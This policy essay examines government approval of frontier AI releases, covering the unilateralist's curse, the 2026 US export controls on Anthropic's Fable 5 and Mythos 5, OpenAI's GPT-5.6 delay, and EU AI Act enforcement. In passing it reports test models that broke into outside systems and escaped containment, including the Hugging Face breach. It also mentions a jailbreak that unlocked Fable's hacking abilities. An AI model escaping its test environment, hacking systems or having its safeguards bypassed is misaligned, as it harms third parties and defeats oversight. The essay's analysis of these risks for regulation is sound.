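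A government could also charge for the risk in advance. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that companies do not count the costs of catastrophic risks when they decide what to release, and that a tax equal to the expected harm would change that. Shavell's 2005 survey points out that a company may be able to pay for expected harm even when it couldn't pay for the disaster. Heron's developer could afford a $20 billion tax but would lose money by releasing the model, so it would keep Heron in the laboratory. Officials could set the tax without estimating Heron's benefits, but they would still have to estimate the probability and size of the catastrophe, which is the hardest part of deciding whether to approve a model.

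### One mistaken developer is enough

Even companies that cared about everyone equally could release too many dangerous models, because it takes only one company to misjudge a model and release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe situations in which any of several people can take an action that affects everybody, and each has an imperfect estimate of whether it would do good. If everyone acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few would do little harm, released some, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

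The reasoning resembles the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. The more people who can act, the more likely it is that at least one will make a large mistake, even if none of them is biased or selfish.

If five developers can each build a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59%. At least one developer therefore releases the model about 41% of the time. If release required a majority to agree, at least three developers would have to make the same mistake, which would happen about 0.9% of the time.

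However, the mistakes may not be independent. The developers might all rely on the same flawed test, or all overlook the same way of misusing a model. The table below includes a case in which a shared flaw misleads every developer 5% of the time. The rest of the time they err independently, at a rate that keeps each developer's total error rate at 10%. The last column assumes each developer has the same 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous.

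| Who has to agree to a release | Dangerous model released, separate errors | Dangerous model released, partly shared errors | Safe model blocked, separate errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five developers | 41% | 28% | 0.001% |
| A majority of the five | 0.9% | 5.1% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 5.0% | 41% |
| Any one developer and a public agency | 4.1% | 6.2% | 10% |

Giving all five developers a veto almost eliminates the release of dangerous models if their errors are independent, but it also lets a single pessimistic developer block a safe one. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and cite the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example. A government that required several agencies to approve each model would have the same problem.

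A government can reduce this risk without being wiser than the companies. The agency in the last row is no better at judging models than the developers, but it helps because a dangerous model must also pass a second judgement that no developer can avoid. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point with a deliberately silly rule, under which the tallest person in the group decides. Height has nothing to do with good judgement, but the rule still removes the bias towards action because the decision no longer goes to the most optimistic person.

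The agency needs its own evidence. If all the errors were shared, the chance of releasing a dangerous model would be 10% under every rule in the table. An agency that read only the developer's test results would add much less than one that ran different tests.

This argument is strongest for open-weight release, because the other four developers can't undo one company's mistake. It is weaker for general release, because the company can still withdraw the model and the others can learn from what happened.

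Developers could also correct for the curse without government involvement. A company that knows four others face the same decision can ask why they are all holding back, and demand stronger evidence before it goes ahead. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people often wrongly regard the curse as a problem even for agents who allow for their own fallibility. Groups can also agree to wait. In 1974, American microbiologists voluntarily paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the following February. But AI companies have much more money at stake in a release than most of those scientists had in their research, and a company that demands stronger evidence than its competitors may lose business to them.

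Another objection is that many valuable things in history happened because someone acted without permission. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues would presumably have opposed it. They concede that it is "not at all clear" that their principle would have improved history overall, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action too much. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses their concession against them. This history is a good reason not to require group approval for every new product. It matters less for a decision that could cost trillions of dollars, since one such mistake could outweigh many missed benefits.

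### Competition can change a company's mind

A company may also release a model that it would hold back if it had no competitors. Suppose tests indicate a 3% chance that Heron would cause a catastrophe. The developer would gain $10 billion from the release but expect to lose $15 billion, so without competitors it would not release the model.

Heron's developer may also have a rival with a similar model. If only the rival releases its model, the developer loses $8 billion of business and still faces a 3% chance of losing everything in the catastrophe. If both release, each earns $5 billion, and the risk stays at about 3% because the models are so alike. The expected results for Heron's developer are as follows.

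| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | $0 | –$23 billion |
| **Developer releases** | –$5 billion | –$10 billion |

The developer should release Heron if it expects its rival to release, and hold back if it expects the rival to hold back. Both companies are best off if neither releases, but both may release because neither can be sure the other will hold back. A public rule that applied to both could give them that assurance. If releasing alone would earn more than $15 billion, each company would want to release whatever the other did, and the rule would need penalties large enough to stop them.

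In the last column, the expected $15 billion loss from a catastrophe is the same whether or not the developer releases Heron, so it doesn't affect the choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds, in a formal model of a race to build human-level AI, that a larger shared catastrophe doesn't make the leading company wait longer, because the company would suffer it even if a competitor deployed first. The paper suggests that a regulator should require a deposit before deployment and return it only if the system proves safe. Only the company that deploys would bear that cost, so the leader would have a reason to wait.

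Each company can slow its own work but not anyone else's, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, and the heads of the leading companies now describe their situation in much the same way. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and said that an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed with him, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already proposed an industry standards body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

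These executives know the pressures better than outsiders do, though slowing down would hurt their businesses less if their competitors had to slow down too. Some of the pressure comes from investors and suppliers. Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure, about 80% of it non-cancellable. A long pause would be expensive for a company with such commitments even if it had no competitors.

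Competition doesn't always push companies to take risks. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra despite strong competitors, and a company that sells to banks and hospitals can gain from a reputation for caution. But Bengio and colleagues found little evidence about how well developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

The harder problem is that a rule helps only if it covers most of the competitors. If the US government could veto Heron but not the rival's model, it would hold back one company without ending the race. Even a law that covered every developer in the United States could leave out those in China. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Amodei thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. The Common Dreams article counters that countries have solved such problems before through treaties and inspections, and that an AI agreement would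 be easier to verify because only a handful of factories make the most advanced chips. That is a reason to seek an agreement, but until then a national veto would have to work without one.

### Should the people at risk have a say?

Some people think that a company shouldn't expose the public to a grave risk without the public's consent, even if it has judged the risk correctly, just as a surgeon who is sure that an operation will help still has to ask the patient. Billions of people can't each consent to Heron's release, and the nearest substitute is a decision by an institution that they can hold to account. A company isn't such an institution, so supporters of this view conclude that a public body should take part.

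The Common Dreams article complains that the public bears the risk "without ever having been asked". Just Security warns that the next company might choose less carefully than Anthropic did with Mythos. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), even Amodei has listed AI companies among the dangers of AI, because they control large data centres, have the most expertise and may be able to influence many millions of users.

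The argument supports giving the public a say, but not necessarily a veto over each model. Voters influence aircraft safety without approving individual planes, because legislators pass general rules and officials apply them. A law that set an acceptable level of risk and punished companies for exceeding it might be enough. Having legislators vote on Heron itself would be much more unusual. The argument also counts against secret reviews, since voters can't hold officials to account for decisions they know nothing about.

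One reply is that very few voters know enough to tell whether Heron's risk was 0.2% or 2%. They don't have to, if they can elect representatives who appoint competent experts and vote those representatives out when things go badly. But this works poorly for rare disasters, because elections do more to control how officials behave in general than to correct a single irreversible mistake. If Heron's risk was 0.2%, an official who approved it would appear to have been right 99.8% of the time, and by the time voters learned otherwise it would be too late.

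Governments also fail. A reader commenting on an article in the online magazine Persuasion cites their poor record on medicine, education and pandemics, and prefers the model of Underwriters Laboratories, an industry-backed body that set standards for electrical safety. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the very slow tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. These are good reasons to limit what officials do themselves, for instance by having them set the acceptable risk and leave much of the testing to private specialists, but they don't explain why a company should have the right to decide how much risk other people face. Still, people at risk want to be safe as well as consulted, so an accountable agency would be a poor choice if it made worse decisions than the company, particularly if politicians could use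 its veto to punish companies they disliked.

National borders limit this argument more than any other. A person in Nigeria may be exposed to the risks of an American model but has no vote in American elections, so approval by the US government would give that person no more say than a company's decision would. A US refusal also would not bind a developer in another country.

National rules can still achieve a lot while most leading developers are in a few countries. But Bostrom and colleagues warn that relying on national laws can move the unilateralist's curse from companies to countries, because the country with the most favourable view of a risky project is the most likely to allow it. If five national regulators each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, there would be a 41% chance that at least one approved it.

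## What happened when the US government stepped in during 2026?

In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration invited developers to show it their models before release, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to delay a launch. It did this without a new law from Congress, and officials worked out much of the process case by case.

### The June order

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April prompted the administration to act. In May, according to Tom's Hardware, President Trump abandoned a draft executive order that would have had the government ask developers for 90 days' access to new models. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, under which the government asks for up to 30 days.

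Under the Federal Register text, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can let officials examine the model and work with them to choose the trusted partners who will get it first. Agencies had 60 days to write a framework for this process.

Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, objected that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful review. He also criticised the lack of clear guidance on what would happen if officials found a threat, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Ten days after Trump signed the order, officials responded to a suspected threat with export controls, which the order doesn't mention.

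The order's wording left room for the Commerce Department to require a licence under export law. Its disclaimer of mandatory licensing applies only to the section on the voluntary framework, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. A company that thought the government had broken its promise couldn't have sued to enforce the order, because under a standard clause it creates no enforceable rights.

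### Why Anthropic withdrew two models

Fable 5 was the first Mythos-class model that Anthropic offered to the public, and it had safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking. Mythos 5 went only to selected partners. In the weeks before Fable's launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. The Decoder cites a press report that officials raised no objection when Anthropic told them about the planned release.

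At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, shortly after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

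Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but that they had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It had watched a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without anyone bypassing their safeguards. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with such a weakness, companies would have to stop releasing new models.

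Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export control agency, gave the government's account to a House committee in July. Members asked him about a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy had raised concerns about the models with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report, but said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job.

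These accounts may be compatible. A call from a worried company could have led officials to evaluate the weakness, and the evaluation could have led to the letter. The accounts differ mainly on how serious the weakness was. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), cites press reports that an American company had warned officials about a technique that gave access to Fable's unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them. Such a technique would be much more serious than the weakness Anthropic described.

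Outsiders have little basis for deciding who was right. Kessler gave the committee a conclusion without the findings behind it. CAISI might have published those findings, but administration officials had told it in June to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Anthropic's account is more detailed, but the company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem and may not have seen everything the government had.

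The government's treatment of a similar model adds to the doubt. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) pointed out that officials made no public objection when OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work whose capabilities rivalled those of Mythos, on 22 June. OpenAI meant its model for security companies and researchers, while Fable was open to hundreds of millions of people, which may explain why officials treated the two differently. It doesn't explain why Lutnick's letter also covered Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. Some observers suspected that Anthropic's existing dispute with the Pentagon had played a part.

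Commerce relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. More than 100 American institutions regained access, according to press reports cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models after further talks about limiting misuse, MeriTalk reported, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. The quick reversal could mean that Anthropic had fixed a real problem or that the original order had been excessive.

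### Is using a model over the internet an export?

BIS usually controls a technology by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can act more quickly by sending an "is informed" letter, in which it tells one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The company can apply for one, but breaks the law if it goes ahead without it. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler told the committee that they do not have to sign off on these letters. He confirmed that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review.

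Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A BIS regulation lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. To use these powers against Fable, Commerce needed to show that the model was something it could control and that giving people access amounted to exporting it.

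Suppose a Canadian engineer working in Seattle on a temporary visa asks Fable to check some code. Nothing crosses a border, but if a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, export law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. This is called a "deemed export". Commerce would argue that Fable is controlled technology and that Anthropic releases it to the engineer by letting Fable answer.

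But the engineer receives only Fable's answer, not its parameters or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone to a technology does not count as releasing it. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS also said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and Mayer Brown found that they were still on the BIS website in June. Congress was also considering giving BIS power over remote access through the Remote Access Security Act, which would hardly be necessary if BIS already had that power.

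Commerce's best reply is that foreign laboratories could distil Fable from its answers, so access may transfer part of the technology. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese developers do this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like a finished program's source code, but this is slow and difficult, and the deemed export rule does not cover finished programs.

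Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested instead that some individual answers could count as technology, such as an answer from Fable that contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. This theory avoids the problem about release, because the user plainly receives the answer. It would also let the government restrict only the harmful answers. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not name any controlled item that they would help someone make.

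The letter was also broad. The regulation on military intelligence applies to particular countries and uses, while the letter covered a Canadian accountant as well as a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown thinks that the public evidence partly supports the concern about foreign military intelligence, but that a worldwide requirement on those grounds has no precedent. Commerce had a stronger case for the foreign employees who worked directly with the models' parameters, since that access probably does release the technology.

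On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the directive. The company argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that Fable's answers were informational materials, which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. The case faced two procedural obstacles. First, the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a plaintiff has to show that Commerce had no authority at all or violated the Constitution. Second, Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and courts usually dismiss a challenge to an order that no longer applies unless the dispute is likely to recur.

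The legal weaknesses did little to help Anthropic in June, because a company that receives such a letter has to comply immediately, and even a strong lawsuit is likely to take longer than nineteen days.

### OpenAI's two-week wait

While Anthropic was negotiating, the White House turned to OpenAI. According to The Information, Sam Altman told staff on 24 June that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the government had asked for this. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

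GPT-5.6 had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks in the company's assessment. In tests on two web browsers, the model found flaws and some components of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI had planned to release the model widely at once, but on 26 June it instead began a preview for about 20 companies.

OpenAI and Axios described the government's role in the preview differently. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the partners. If officials could reject a customer, they were doing more than reviewing the model. OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users who needed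 them, including people defending computer systems. The company had agreed to it because it thought this was the best way to get a wide release within weeks.

CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). A White House official objected to the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of a release were entirely up to the company.

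OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July. According to Fortune (2026), the company had said that government leaders gave it a green light. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks.

The White House correctly said that no law required OpenAI to wait, but the company waited 13 days and changed its plans as a result of the talks. The changes may have made GPT-5.6 safer, but the government has not published evaluation results that would allow outsiders to tell.

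### A framework that few people can read

On 3 August, a White House official announced that the framework required by the June order was complete. The order makes the hacking tests and the threshold for covered models classified, but not the framework. The White House still chose not to publish the framework. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast ..." the official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

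Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Staff from a larger group of companies saw the final version at a meeting the next day but could not scan or photograph it, so some have since had to rely on memory. Nolan (2026) reported that companies the White House didn't invite know even less, which worries smaller laboratories.

*Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) gives a partial account from people who attended. The framework covers closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During the review, which lasts up to 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with limits on which employees can use it and detailed access logs. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and they encouraged companies to submit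 models that are nearly final.

In Axios's *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), one industry source summed up the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". That may work for the three or four companies that talk to officials every week, but it is much less helpful to a company that has just caught up with them and has to decide whether to postpone a launch.

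The framework leaves out open-weight models. That is hard to justify on safety grounds, because open-weight release is the only kind a company can't reverse. If OpenAI built a dangerous model, it could avoid the framework by releasing the model's weights, which is the more dangerous option. Other reasons for the exemption are that independent researchers and smaller firms depend on open models, and that American restrictions would not stop Chinese developers from publishing theirs.

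Reviewing nearly finished models gives officials a more accurate picture of what the public will use, but the review happens after the company has trained the model and perhaps used it internally for months. That is too late to prevent accidents during testing, like the Hugging Face breach, and the final framework included no procedure for reporting such accidents to the public.

It is reasonable for the government to keep its hacking tests secret. If it published them, companies could train models to do well on them, and hostile states would learn which abilities worried American officials most. But these reasons do not apply to the deadlines, the list of reviewing offices or how a company can contest a decision. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, criticised the administration for hiding the criteria, the companies involved and the reasoning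 behind each evaluation.

The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There was no sign of a public version by early December. It is also unclear which models the government has reviewed since August. The National Security Agency's deputy director said that month that the agency has a leading role and wants access to "all" models, but he did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

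CAISI has also become less visible. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has no permanent director, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Critics fear that politics could influence its findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention.

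### The White House accord

By September several companies had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The administration then asked companies to do more themselves. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump wants the government to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

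Each company promised four layers of control, which the law firm Crowell & Moring describes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Internal controls should monitor models during training and deployment, including for dangerous biological, chemical and hacking abilities, and stop them from accessing systems they should not. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes problems. An outside auditor makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the board oversees the team and the auditor and receives their reports.

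The accord goes further than the June order by covering training as well as release. But it gives the government no role in deciding whether a model is safe enough. The company hires the auditor, and its own directors receive the results. Trump called the approach "tremendous self-policing". The signatories agreed only that it might make sense to turn the accord's steps into law "over time".

On 4 October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. They have 120 days, until the beginning of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Trump asked them to consult companies, consumers, public interest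 groups and religious organisations, but did not ask them to approve models.

In November the Associated Press noted that the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor compliance with the accord. Officials met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company should have formed its internal team, hired an auditor and announced a process for introducing the controls. Minimum standards for the controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee review compliance by then. These deadlines make the accord easier to check, though the White House announced no penalty for missing them.

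### Is this licensing in all but name?

Adam Conner makes the fullest case that the US government now licenses frontier models in practice. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, he argues that the president now determines the standards for powerful models, who gets early access and when they can be released to the public. He makes the same claim in his Lawfare article, so the two pieces count as one opinion. Conner works for a liberal think tank that often opposes Trump, but he accepts that the export controls on Mythos may have been legitimate and thinks a president may need a temporary power to restrict models.

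Lawyers had seen this possibility earlier. An analysis of the June order on Mondaq, which carries law firms' articles, warned that taking part might prove close to mandatory, because a company that refused could attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, found no penalty for staying out, but suggested that a company that did so might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner.

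The events of 2026 fit the strict definition of approval, under which a company has to wait for a yes, only in part.

| Models | Could the company lawfully go ahead without a yes? | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-Cyber update | Yes | Released it on 22 June, with no public objection from officials |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at launch | Yes | Released both after the government had helped test Fable's safeguards |
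| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the June letter | No, for any foreign national | Withdrew both until the government relaxed the controls |
| GPT-5.6 | Yes | Delayed the wide release for 13 days while officials tested the model |
| Open-weight models | Yes | Can publish without review under the August framework |

Only the June letter legally required permission, and it came after the release. It worked first as a stop order and then, until the end of the month, as a licensing requirement for two named models.

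The GPT-5.6 case is better evidence for Conner's argument. OpenAI could have refused, but the government had forced OpenAI's main rival to shut down two models less than two weeks before Altman spoke to his staff. OpenAI may also have had ordinary reasons to cooperate, such as wanting a good relationship with a large customer and help finding weaknesses. A single case can't show how much each reason mattered.

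Kessler's testimony to Congress makes it harder to dismiss the threat of export controls on companies that decline to volunteer. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked how the government could make the next company come forward if the process was voluntary. Kessler, a senior official, replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June order.

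"Licensing in all but name" therefore fairly describes the pressure on an American company with a closed model that is exceptionally good at hacking. The phrase is too broad for the rest of the industry, because less capable models and open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, and a company can still train a model and use it internally without asking permission. OpenAI also cited its own test results, rather than a government decision, as its reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

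Unlike a licence, the arrangement also doesn't give companies the normal assurance that the government will not change its mind without a reason. Officials had helped test Fable's safeguards and reportedly had no objection to its launch, but Commerce restricted the model shortly afterwards. If the White House never grants permission, as its official said in July, a company that has passed a review has no permission to cite if the government later restricts its model.

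## What do the European Union, China and the United Kingdom require?

American developers have to rely on private meetings to learn much of what the White House expects. The European Union and China have published rules on what developers must submit, to whom and by when, while the United Kingdom has relied on companies to consent to testing. Of the three, only China makes developers wait for officials before a public launch, and those officials look mainly for dangers other than catastrophes.

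### The European Union: notice before training, a report by release

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" in the EU, wherever the companies are based. These models are, in effect, frontier models, and harm from them could spread widely. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it.

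If Heron's developer plans to use 4 × 10^25 operations and sell access in Europe, Article 52 of the Act requires it to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of learning that Heron will cross the threshold. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that companies should estimate the total operations before the main training run begins, because they reserve their chips in advance. The notice may therefore be due before training starts. It must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the company reached it, but it does not have to describe what Heron might be able to do.

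The company can argue in its notice that Heron is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It would have to show that Heron will be weaker than the leading models, because the Commission does not accept planned safeguards as a reason for exemption. If the company sends no notice, the Commission can itself classify Heron as posing systemic risk and fine the company. But the procedure does not let the Commission refuse permission for the training run.

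The Act requires a developer to evaluate its model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A voluntary code explains how to do this, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, so it must show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

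The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks each developer to finish a safety framework at least two weeks before release. The framework divides each major risk into measurable levels and describes the safeguards each level requires. The company then tests Heron, allows a margin for errors in the tests, and goes ahead only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. The company chooses its own definition of "acceptable", though it must justify that definition.

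By the time Heron goes on the market, the company must give a Model Report to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. It must include all the relevant test results, at least five randomly chosen examples from each test, and any reports from outside evaluators. The company must also explain how it made its decision and whether anyone outside the company, including a government, influenced it. An American developer that had delayed a model at the White House's request might have to tell the AI Office, unless national security law prevented it.

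If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. Officials might then receive Heron's complete test results three weeks after its public release. This is notification rather than approval, since the AI Office does not have to reply and the company can launch without a reply.

The Act exempts some open-source models from part of its rules, but not models with systemic risk. If the company published Heron's weights, it would still have to submit the same report. The American framework of August 2026, by contrast, excludes open-weight models.

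### What the Commission can do since August

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Until then, it depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered access to a new model while Anthropic was under pressure to let EU institutions examine Mythos. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began.

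The Commission no longer needs a company's consent to act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a sequence of powers that begins with demands for documents and information. If these are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. Article 93 then lets it "request" that a company reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore effectively order a company to take a model off the EU market.

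The fine alone might not deter a company. If Heron's developer had a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, while the release in the earlier example was worth $10 billion to the company. The threat of losing European customers would probably matter more.

According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate a model before release. However, the evaluation would not delay the launch, so officials would need to learn about Heron early and finish quickly, especially if the company planned to publish the weights.

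The AI Office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and turn to formal powers if they fail, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). If a company offers to reduce a risk during formal talks, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Talks would give a company much more warning than Anthropic had in June, when Lutnick's letter took effect at once. They would also be slow in an emergency, though Article 93 makes them optional.

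The Commission's first regulatory step was to send information requests in August to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission is interested in OpenAI and Anthropic because models undergoing tests broke into other organisations' systems in the summer. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they told the public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October the AI Office sent the companies formal questions about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It did so on the advice of its panel of scientific experts, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine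 su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month but might wait until January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Another clause exempts research and testing before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law applies to models that escape from a test. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers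 have since disputed how far the law reaches.

According to a Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico, the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but they become applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Act would not require a company to prevent an escape until one had already happened.

The Commission's own guidelines give it a better argument. They treat a model's life as beginning with the main training run and count later versions by the same developer as the same model. The developer must assess systemic risks throughout that life. If OpenAI went on to sell a model it had been testing, its assessment should have covered the tests too. Bloomberg's sources similarly describe the incidents as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research. But the guidelines do not bind the EU's Court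 of Justice, which ultimately decides what the Act means.

This argument also does not cover a model that a company never sells. According to Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach found that an "internal-only research model" played the broadest confirmed role. Andrš argues that such models may still fall under the Act. A passage in the Act's introductory recitals supports this view. It excuses developers from their obligations for some models they use purely internally, but states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals do not create duties by themselves.

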